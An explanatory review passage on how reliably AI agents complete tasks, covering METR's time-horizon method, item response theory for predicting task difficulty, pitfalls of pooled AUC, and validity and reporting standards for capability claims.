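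Consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could complete a task often failed on repeat attempts. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which covers consistency, how well models handle technical faults and reworded instructions, and how well they judge their own chances of success. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

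Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to attempt a task. Part of the reason may also be that the formula counts an agent as consistent if it fails every time. The study used only 26 τ-bench tasks and one agent set-up per benchmark, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

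Inconsistency matters more when no one checks an agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to someone who reviews its output but unacceptable if it works alone.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known average for AI agents is the *time horizon*, which METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced in 2025. It expresses an agent's ability as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

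1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where there are no reliable times, an expert's estimate may replace them.
2. The AI agent attempts each task about six times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A logistic curve, the same method Hart and Cooke used for sex offenders, predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

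If *t* is the length of the task and *h* the horizon, the curve says that the odds of success are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

At *t* = *h* the odds are even. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The length at which it would succeed 80% of the time was only about 70 minutes. Those two figures imply a slope of about 0.6 and the following chances:

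| Length of task for a human | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The horizon does not measure how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### What 50% means for one task

A predicted success rate of 50% on two-hour tasks could describe an agent that always completes half of them and always fails the rest, or one that has a 50% chance on each task. According to METR, the truth is in between. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

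Suppose its success rate on the mixed tasks was 50%. Then its chance of completing a random task from this range five times in a row was about 34%, much closer to agent A's 50% than to agent B's 3%. Trying the task once would have changed the chance of success on the next attempt from 50% to 83% after a success, or to 17% after a failure.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in METR's data on 26 AI models and 228 tasks. If only a task's length mattered, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Tasks of equal length evidently differ a lot in how hard they are for an AI, and the time horizon averages over those differences.

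Nguyen and Fithian estimate that tasks taking a person 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI models, although outside this range difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. If one task takes a person 5 minutes and another takes 25, there is therefore little reason to expect the agent to do better on the shorter one.

(Researchers can also try to predict success from other features of a task, which is the subject of the next section.)

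### How precisely METR knows the horizon

METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. To calculate the interval, METR's researchers repeatedly take random samples of their tasks and results and refit the curve each time. One of the method's main developers says they have no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

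This interval is for a group-level number, so even if the horizon were known to be exactly 4 hours 49 minutes, a task of that length would still have a predicted 50% chance of success. With a slope of 0.6, the predicted chance for such a task would be 36% if the horizon were at the lower end of the interval and 70% if it were at the upper end.

The interval is wide because the suite has few long tasks. Its 228 tasks range in length from one second to 30 hours. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in the original suite took between one and four hours, the range that determined the estimates for most of 2025.

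The estimated horizons also depend on the choice of curve. Language models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures. A few of them therefore flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon of the strongest models and lowers their 80% horizon. METR tested this by rescoring Opus 4.6 as if it had completed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the rescored results were better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

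Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of a handful of tasks. Most of these changes fall within the confidence intervals, but more because the intervals are wide than because the estimates are stable.

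By May 2026 METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with a new suite that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, so the horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 illustrate the method rather than what AI can do today.

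The models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. An agent with a time horizon of a week may still fail at some jobs that take a day.

### Why a horizon of X hours does not cover every task under X hours

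METR explicitly says that a 12-hour horizon does not mean a manager can hand over every task that takes less than 12 hours. Some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are damaging and hard to notice.

The curve for Opus 4.6 reaches a 98% success rate only for tasks of about one minute, or about eight minutes if the 9-hour version of the curve is right. Neither figure is trustworthy, because the data provide little information about such high success rates, but both are a tiny fraction of 12 hours.

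The manager's tasks may also differ from METR's. METR mostly uses software tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check, and it times people who are new to the project. An employee who knows the company's code may need much less time for the same work. In one comparison, horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

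Success rates differ by task even within one company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only about a quarter of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). This is the reference class problem again. An engineer who relied on the 46% for such a coding task would greatly overestimate the agents' chance of success.

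### What it takes to claim 99%

Suppose an agent completes a task six times out of six. If its true success rate were 61%, it would do that about one time in twenty (.61⁶ ≈ .05). Six successes therefore rule out rates below 61% with 95% confidence, but not rates of 70% or 80%. GPT-5 may sometimes fail some of the tasks that it "always" completed.

To support a claim of at least 99% by the same standard, *n* successes in a row must be unlikely at any lower rate:

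$$.99^n \le .05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln .05}{\ln .99} \approx 298.1$$

That takes 299 trials without a single failure. The same calculation gives the minimum for other claims:

| Claimed success rate | Trials needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 |
| At least 95% | 59 |
| At least 98% | 149 |
| At least 99% | 299 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 |

Supporting a claim of 99% success takes 299 trials with no failures, or 473 with one. An agent has to be considerably better than 99% to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% will get through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 99.9% will do so 74% of the time.

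To find out whether an agent can reliably do one particular task, a company needs to run that task 299 times, but finding out how it does on a type of task takes 299 different tasks of that type. Running 60 tasks five times each gives 300 results, but they aren't independent. For an agent like A, the four repeat runs of each task add no information, so the company has only 60 independent trials. In the Sonnet study, 78% of the variance in scores came from differences between tasks. At that level, 300 such results are equivalent to about 73 independent ones.

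METR reaches a similar number, estimating that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task lengths, more than the 228 in its whole suite. If the tasks were too similar, the sample could miss the type of task on which the agent fails in practice.

To measure a 99% horizon, a benchmark needs far fewer than 1% of its tasks to be faulty. If 2% had a wrong answer key or impossible instructions, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Existing benchmarks can have much higher error rates. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

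Even a well-supported 99% success rate can describe an agent like A, which always fails the same one task in a hundred. A customer who needs that task done every morning would see the agent fail each time.

### What the averages are good for

If a company needs 1,000 different tasks done once each, and they are like those in the benchmark, either agent will complete about 500 of them, so the company doesn't have to know whether its agent resembles A or B. As with hiring, the average is the right number to use for someone who deals with many cases and can tolerate the failures.

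Averages also show how fast AI is improving. If METR overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, using different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. A consistent error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

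That analysis cannot account for one error that could change the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to faster people, it would have underestimated the length of those tasks in particular, and therefore the horizons of the strongest models.

The trend also held when METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, with a doubling time since 2019 of 196 days on the old suite and 197 on the new one. But for models since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, so the recent pace is less certain than the long-run pace. Faisal gives about 3.6 months (110 days) for the November update.

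Nguyen and Fithian also estimated the models' abilities on a scale that doesn't convert them into human working time. After rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's. This is good evidence that ranking the models by their horizons is sensible, even where the number of hours is doubtful.

A rough average can be enough to correct a forecast. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally but still concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

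## Predicting whether an AI agent will succeed at a particular task

The time a task takes a person only roughly predicts whether an agent will succeed at it. Other agents' results are a better predictor, because a task that most agents fail will probably be hard for the next agent too. *Item response theory* is a method for turning such results into forecasts. Psychologists developed it for exams in which nobody knows the students' abilities or the difficulty of the questions in advance.

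### Ability minus difficulty

The simplest version, the *Rasch model*, gives every agent one number for its ability, θ, and every task one number for its difficulty, *b*. The chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower.

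Researchers estimate these numbers from a table of which agents solved which tasks. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that would make those results most likely. If every agent has tried every task equally often, ranking the agents by ability gives the same order as ranking them by success rate, but the model also puts agents and tasks on a common scale.

*CWE-bench* (2026), a test of defensive computer security, fits the model to 250 tasks. Three tiers of agents have predicted chances of success of 77%, 61% and 42% on the task of median difficulty. For a task one unit harder, the formula gives 55%, 37% and 21%. The difficulty of 66 tasks exceeds the strongest agent's ability, so the model predicts that this agent will fail each of them more often than not.

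METR's time-horizon curve is a special case of the same formula, in which a task's difficulty depends only on the logarithm of the time it takes a person. The Rasch model drops that restriction but still assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent. This assumption seems roughly right for coding agents. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) analysed repeated runs of two Llama models on 522 software problems. Problem difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in results, and differences between runs of the same model on the same problem accounted for 42%. Only 4.6% came from one model being better at particular problems. However, the study covered only two models from one family, so its results may not generalise to other agents.

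### Estimating difficulty before any agent tries the task

The Rasch model needs results, so on its own it can't predict anything about a new task. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimate difficulty from the task itself. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python software projects, which an agent solves by changing the code until it passes a set of tests. Running one agent on the whole set costs about $350 to $500. Their method has four steps:

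1. Fit the Rasch model to published results, which gives the difficulty of every task that agents have already tried.
2. Describe each task in numbers. One language model converts the problem and its reference solution into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Another rates the task on scales such as how complex the fix is, and a third explores the project's files and rates those.
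3. Find the weighted sum of these numbers that best matches the difficulties from step 1.
4. Calculate the same weighted sum for a new task and put it into the formula as *b*, along with the agent's known ability.

Ge and colleagues repeatedly hid a fifth of the tasks and predicted which agents would solve them. The table gives the AUC for ranking successes above failures. The last column is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because its model was given all the results, including the hidden ones.

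| Benchmark | Agent's success rate only | With predicted difficulty | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | .718 | .841 | .945 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software problems) | .656 | .763 | .918 |
| GSO (making programs faster) | .718 | .787 | .916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work in a command line) | .732 | .792 | .932 |

Predicted difficulty closes 30% to 54% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, a considerable gain for a method that never runs an agent on the new task.

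The best figures, however, depend on having tests and a reference solution for each task, which a customer usually lacks. An engineer with a new bug has only a description of the problem and the project's code. Using just those two sources, ratings by language models give an AUC of .797 on SWE-bench Verified, and adding the tests and solution raises it to .845. On GSO, the description and code give .713, no better than predicting from the agent's success rate alone.

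Predictions are also weaker for a benchmark on which no agent has results yet. When Ge and colleagues trained the method on three benchmarks and tested it on a fourth, the AUC was .67 to .70 for SWE-bench Pro and .72 to .74 for GSO, compared with baselines of .57 and .64. They describe such predictions as a coarse first estimate. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each task's demands on 18 scales instead of giving it a single difficulty. It reports that these ratings predict success on single tasks better than embeddings do, especially on new benchmarks.

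Predicting a new agent's results is easier, as long as other agents have already tried the tasks. Ge and colleagues treat an agent's ability as the sum of its language model's ability and that of its *scaffold*, the software the model uses tools through. For new combinations of a known model and a known scaffold, their predictions have an AUC of .930 on SWE-bench Verified, close to the ceiling.

### How much of the AUC comes from knowing the agent

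Suppose a strong agent solves 80 of 100 tasks and a weak agent solves 20 of the same 100. A forecaster who knows nothing about the tasks gives every run by the strong agent an 80% chance and every run by the weak agent a 20% chance. To calculate the AUC, pair each success with each failure:

| Success by | Failure by | Share of pairs | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | Weak agent | 64% | Right |
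| Either agent | The same agent | 32% | Tied (counts as half) |
| Weak agent | Strong agent | 4% | Wrong |

The AUC is .64 + .16, or .80. But this forecaster can't help an engineer decide which tasks to give the strong agent, because the forecast is 80% for every task.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, show that the same thing happens with real results. Their data cover 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and 497 agents released between 2023 and 2026. If agent *a* succeeds at task *t* and agent *a′* fails at task *t′*, the Rasch model ranks the pair correctly when the first difference between ability and predicted difficulty is larger than the second:

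$$\text{AUC} = P(\theta_a - \hat b_t > \theta_{a'} - \hat b_{t'})$$

If every task has the same predicted difficulty, the difficulties cancel and only the agents' abilities remain. Krsteski and Meyer tried this and several other ways of assigning difficulties:

| Difficulty assigned to each task | AUC | Pairs of tasks from one benchmark in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the actual results | .937 | 100% |
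| The average of its benchmark | .806 | 0% (all tied) |
| The same for all tasks | .715 | 0% (all tied) |
| Fitted difficulties, randomly shuffled | .610 | 50% |

An AUC of .806 would look respectable in a paper, although this method can't tell any two tasks in a benchmark apart.

Krsteski and Meyer therefore measure how well a predictor orders the tasks within each benchmark, using a *rank correlation* (a correlation between positions in two rankings). This correlation is only .09 for the length of the task's description, and .19 for how uncertain a small language model is about each next word in a written analysis of the task. Combining all their information gives .399, or .225 for a benchmark that the predictor has not seen. Other statistical methods achieved correlations of up to .475 and .295, respectively. The predictors put about 68% of pairs of tasks in the right order on known benchmarks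 and at best 60% on new ones, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

A related study with more data found much the same. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) predicted the difficulty of 9,299 tasks with a rank correlation of .51, but using each benchmark's average alone gave .47. Within benchmarks, the correlation was .30.

### What the criticism leaves standing

Ge and colleagues had already compared their method with a forecast from each agent's success rate, so the rise in AUC from .718 to .841 on SWE-bench Verified can't come from knowing which agent ran. They also tested new tasks one benchmark at a time, so differences between benchmarks can't explain the rise either. The criticism does apply to anyone who quotes the .841 without the .718.

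The rank correlation of .399 isn't a direct test of that method, because Krsteski and Meyer included many kinds of work besides coding and did not give their predictors the reference solutions. Predictions of difficulty may well be more accurate for tasks that have such solutions.

Studying a single agent avoids the problem of unequal abilities. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, used up to eight runs by one agent on each of 45,769 tasks. They predicted whether at least one run would succeed from facts such as the size of the project and the number of separate places the solution changes. The AUC was .863. Their predictions explained 41% of the variance in success rates and were off by an average of 28 percentage points per task, compared with more than 40 points if they had predicted the overall average for every task.

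Even this result may partly reflect differences between groups. The tasks came from only 1,553 projects, and Al-Haque and Johnson divided them into training and test sets by task, so their program could learn from other tasks in the same project. Facts about the project alone gave an AUC of .839, compared with .599 for the wording of the task alone. Those facts presumably change little between tasks in the same project, so the program may mostly have learned which projects are hard.

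The AUC that can be reached by knowing only which agent ran also depends on which agents are in the sample. Among the seven fairly recent models that Shi and Assunção compared on SWE-bench Verified, knowing the model gave an AUC of .567, much less than the .715 in Krsteski and Meyer's data. A predictor with an AUC of .75 would be much more impressive on those seven models than on a mixture of agents from 2023 and 2026.

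(A task's fitted difficulty can also include defects in the task. Only 9% of attempts succeeded on one SWE-bench Verified task that Krsteski and Meyer's predictor rated as about average. An audit by OpenAI had found that its description left out necessary information.)

### Pooling unlike groups

The same arithmetic applies whenever researchers calculate one AUC from several groups. Some pairs of a success and a failure come from the same group, and the others from different groups. If *w* is the share of pairs from the same group,

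$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

With many groups, *w* is tiny, and the pooled AUC depends almost entirely on how well the tool separates the groups. A risk tool tested on a mixture of 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds could get a good AUC using only age, but it wouldn't help a parole board compare two 20-year-olds.

Programs that monitor an AI agent at work are an extreme case. They are meant to detect when a run is going wrong, so that the user can stop it and save money. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempts two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A program that uses no information from the runs, and scores each run by its task's failure rate, has a pooled AUC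 of .90 but an AUC of .50 among the ten runs of either task.

In a collection of 80,036 runs, they compared this kind of program with one that reads what the agent has done so far:

| Information used | Pooled AUC | AUC among runs of the same task by the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Past failure rate of that model on that task | .945 | .500 |
| First 5 turns of the run | .686 | .543 |
| First 20 turns of the run | .746 | .653 |

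The program that reads the run looks far worse on the pooled measure, but only its predictions give any information about whether *this* run will fail. At least early in the run, they give little. In simulations on another set of runs, stopping runs early was worthwhile only if the AUC within a task reached about .84 to .93.

The past failure rate is still useful for deciding which tasks to attempt, because that decision depends on the differences between tasks. With a fixed budget, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues solved more tasks by choosing which ones to attempt than by stopping runs that looked bad.

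Confusing the two decisions can lead a user to retry the wrong runs. In an example by Shi and Assunção, half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of success on the easy ones and a 10% chance on the hard ones. Nine out of ten failures then occur on hard tasks. An alarm that is triggered only by hard tasks will catch these failures, but retrying them will work only 10% of the time. It will miss the failures on easy tasks, where a retry would work 90% of the time.

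Comparing runs of the same task isn't enough if different models performed them. In Shi and Assunção's data, programs that read the run predicted success with an AUC of .60 to .61 among runs of the same task by different models. Predicting from the model's identity alone gave an AUC of .72.

Researchers have found the same inflation in predictions of whether a language model's answer is right. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) reconstructed a published method that uses a model's internal state after four tokens (words or parts of words). The method's AUC was .849 across problems and .496 among attempts at the same problem. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a measure of how certain a model is about each word had a pooled AUC of .799, but .583 among attempts at the same question.

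Some measures remain much more predictive after accounting for difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares attempts at questions of equal estimated difficulty and finds that a model's stated confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUC of .74. A method that also uses the model's record on earlier questions reaches .79. Some of this predictive power may come from information about which questions are hard for that particular model, since the compared attempts could be at different questions.

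Medical researchers made this mistake before anyone was testing AI agents. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) examined programs that use smartphone data to track people's mood. Some people are usually happier than others, so guessing each person's own average every day can explain more than 80% of the variance in some measures of mood, but it can't tell a doctor when a patient is getting worse. About 77% of the studies reviewed didn't compare their programs with this guess. The paper proposes reporting "user lift", which is how much a program reduces the error compared with always guessing that person's average.

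### When benchmarks correlate across models

A company may also hope that a model's scores on existing benchmarks predict how well it will do a different kind of work. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested part of this idea with a public leaderboard from July 2026 that had scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 model configurations (the same model with a different effort setting counts separately). Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls "economic", imitate paid professional work or tool use over many steps.

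Scores on different benchmarks were strongly correlated, with an average rank correlation of .79. Models' average scores on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in their scores on an economic one. Using three underlying factors instead of one average raised this to 81%, so the benchmarks contain a little more information than a single ranking does. The gain depended on the statistical method, and with methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the average.

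Much of this agreement comes from comparing older models with newer ones. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and release date explained about half the variance in the main factor behind the scores. A buyer usually chooses between models available at the same time, for which the correlations may be weaker. When Zhu adjusted all scores for release date, the main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the size of this drop is very uncertain because there were only 96 configurations.

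A high correlation across models also doesn't show how often any of them will succeed. In a set of legal tasks in the Messier data, an attempt counts as successful only if it passes every check. The average attempt passed 29% of the checks, but only 0.17% of attempts passed all of them. The two ways of scoring ranked the five agents almost identically, with a correlation of .975. A law firm could therefore use either score to choose the best of the five, but it would greatly overestimate how often that agent finishes a job correctly if it relied on the 29%.

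Zhu predicted benchmark scores only from other benchmark scores, which doesn't show whether any of them predict performance in professional work. To find out, researchers would have to give the same models real assignments and have people assess the results independently of the benchmarks.

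## How to state a claim about capability

People who design psychological and educational tests ask whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test's scores for a particular use, rather than whether the test itself is valid. Following this rule would prevent many of the mistakes described so far. *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing (2014 Edition)*, which the American Psychological Association publishes jointly with the National Council on Measurement in Education and the American Educational Research Association, says it is incorrect to use the phrase "the validity of the test" without further qualification. For example, a mathematics test that is good at placing students in next year's courses may be a poor way to judge their teachers, because the results also depend on who is in the class.

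Samuel Messick argued in 1995 that validity is a judgement about what scores mean and how people use them, including the consequences. In 2013 Michael Kane described how to examine such a judgement. His method involves writing out every step from the score to the decision and supporting each one with evidence, with more evidence for more ambitious claims.

Suppose a school uses a mathematics test to decide who may take an advanced course. The school assumes that the course requires certain skills and that the test covers them. It also assumes that students would score about the same on another set of questions, that the scores don't depend much on how well students write, and that it can measure success in the course. Finally, it assumes that students with higher scores do better in the course. A correlation between test scores and course grades is direct evidence only for this last assumption.

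### Two sound studies that don't connect

AI developers and their customers often build such an argument from studies by different people. Reynolds (2026) shows in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that every study can be right and the conclusion still wrong. In one of his examples, one study finds that a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions that come with the relevant texts, and another finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos drafted by an AI research tool. Together, these findings do not establish that the reviewed memos are nearly always right.

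But suppose that in 20% of requests the tool overlooks a court decision that settles the matter, which is a serious defect in a memo. Both percentages would still be true, because the benchmark doesn't require the model to search for anything and the review study counted only invented citations.

Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false statements or invented sources) because the tools draw on real legal databases. Reynolds cites a 2025 test by Magesh and colleagues in which the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries.

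To find such gaps, Reynolds describes the start and end of each step by five things: the object, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. This is the comparison for a law firm that wants to rely on a benchmark score:

| | Benchmark | The firm's use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a language model | The model, a legal database, the firm's prompts and a lawyer's review |
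| Population | New questions written from the benchmark's templates | Two kinds of request that the firm receives |
| Conditions | Fixed prompt and scoring | The firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | A correct answer | A serious defect left in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

Both columns are about "legal tasks", but all five rows differ, and the firm needs evidence for each difference that could matter.

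Even when all five match, combining two studies can give the wrong answer. Suppose lawyers review 100 drafts from a system with a high benchmark score and 100 from one with a low score:

| | High-scoring system | Low-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 40 |
| Defects that the lawyers catch | 5 | 40 |
| Defective memos after review | 5 | 0 |

The lawyers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%, but the high-scoring system is the worse choice because its defects are harder to catch. It leaves out court decisions, which are hard to notice, while the other system invents citations that any lawyer can spot. Applying the 90% rate to both systems would wrongly suggest that the lawyers miss one defective memo from the high-scoring system and four from the other.

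In general, let *B* be the benchmark score, *D* whether the draft is defective and *Z* whether the final memo is. Then

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_{d} P(Z \mid D=d, B)\,P(D=d \mid B)$$

A study of benchmark scores and drafts can supply the last term. The term before it is the chance that a defect survives review *for systems with that score*. A study that reports a single average for all systems doesn't provide that chance.

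Reynolds acknowledges that Kane's framework already allows for such assumptions. He adds a routine for finding them when nobody designed the studies to fit together.

### Testing the firm's own cases

The firm can often avoid the long argument by testing what it plans to do. In Reynolds's main example, an employment-law group in Ontario considers a tool that drafts one-page memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice an employee should get. The group takes 200 past requests on each question, and before anyone sees the tool's drafts, two lawyers list the court decisions that each memo must cite. The tool then writes two drafts per request, one of them with similar but irrelevant cases placed near the top of its search results.

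The group decides in advance what would count as success. It must be able to say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos have a serious defect, and no memo may contain a citation that leads nowhere. Reynolds made up these results to show how the method works:

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound on the defect rate | Citations that lead nowhere | Verdict |
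|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Notice period, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

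Under ordinary conditions, the tool's defect rate is 0.5% for termination clauses and 9% for notice periods. The average, 4.75%, is not accurate for either kind of request. The firm can use the tool for termination clauses, with a lawyer's review, but should not use it for notice periods.

The "supported" and "unresolved" verdicts differ by only one defect, so the firm shouldn't conclude that irrelevant cases make a difference. Finding no bad citations in 200 memos is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%. The firm chose the 3% limit itself and has to justify it by the harm a defective memo can do.

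This study doesn't show whether benchmark scores predict defects. The firm tested only one system, which has a single benchmark score, so the score can't explain why some requests went wrong and others didn't. The firm would have to give the same requests to several systems to find out, but it doesn't need to know this for its own decision.

A small firm may not be able to afford 400 test cases with independent reference lists. Reynolds suggests that it check a modest number of closed files, run the tool alongside normal work for a while, and claim correspondingly less. One risk is that a developer can narrow a failed claim until it passes. Writing down the claim before seeing the results limits this risk.

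### How developers report results now

Most AI benchmarks come with much less information than this. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Most articles (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

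The review covers leading conferences up to 2024, so practice may have improved since. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released on their own. A single expert judged most articles, and where two did, they agreed only moderately. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but 16% is so low that statistical testing was very probably uncommon.

GSM8K is a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid measure of school mathematics. A developer who cites a GSM8K score as evidence of logical reasoning in general is making a broader claim, which needs more evidence.

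Omitting the baseline can be just as misleading. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. A customer who didn't know this would greatly overestimate an agent that scored 50%.

Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. The correction matters because two raters who each approve 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time (.9² + .1²). Caban chose the papers to cover the main kinds of problem, so 26 in 55 isn't an estimate for the whole field.

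Developers also rarely justify their method of turning answers into a score. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that a simple average treats every question as equally informative about a model's capability. Some versions of item response theory give certain questions more weight, so two models with the same share of correct answers can receive different ability estimates. Jo and Wilson want developers to state and justify their choice on an "Evaluation Card", though they don't think one method is always best.

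### What the reporting standards require

The testing Standards hold developers responsible for evidence about the uses they recommend. An employer who uses a test for something else has to supply the evidence for that use. Several of the Standards' rules on reliability (how consistent scores are when people take a test again) address problems from earlier sections:

- Developers should report the typical measurement error in the same units as the score, and report it near the pass mark if there is one.
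- If a test sorts people into categories, developers should estimate what percentage would land in the same category a second time.
- If developers correct a reliability figure for restricted range, they should publish the uncorrected figure too.
- A test for several age groups needs separate figures for each, because pooling the ages makes the test look more reliable than it is.

Under the Standards, it is also unacceptable to report only that "the reliability of test X is .90". The developer should state who took the test, when they took it, and how the researchers calculated the figure.

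Measurement error is easy to confuse with error in predicting an outcome. A page from the National Academies Press suggests telling readers, with 95% confidence, that "this student's true score falls between x and y". The true score is the average the student would get over many repetitions of the test. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 and the reliability is .90, the typical measurement error is 15 × √(1 − .90), or 4.7 points, and the 95% margin is about 9 points either way. If the test correlates .30 with job performance, the 95% margin for predicting an applicant's performance, on a scale with the same standard deviation, is 28 points. A recruiter who saw only the 9-point margin would be far too confident about how the applicant will perform.

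The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding rules for medical prediction models in a 27-item checklist, which covers both traditional statistics and machine learning. It defines evaluating a model as estimating how well it ranks patients, how well calibrated it is and how useful it is for decisions. The patients in the evaluation should represent those the model is meant for, and none of them should have been in the data used to build it. Collins and colleagues avoid the word "validated", since "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". For example, a model that worked in Leuven in 2015 may not work in Rome in 2026. The checklist can't fix a bad study, but it helps readers recognise one.

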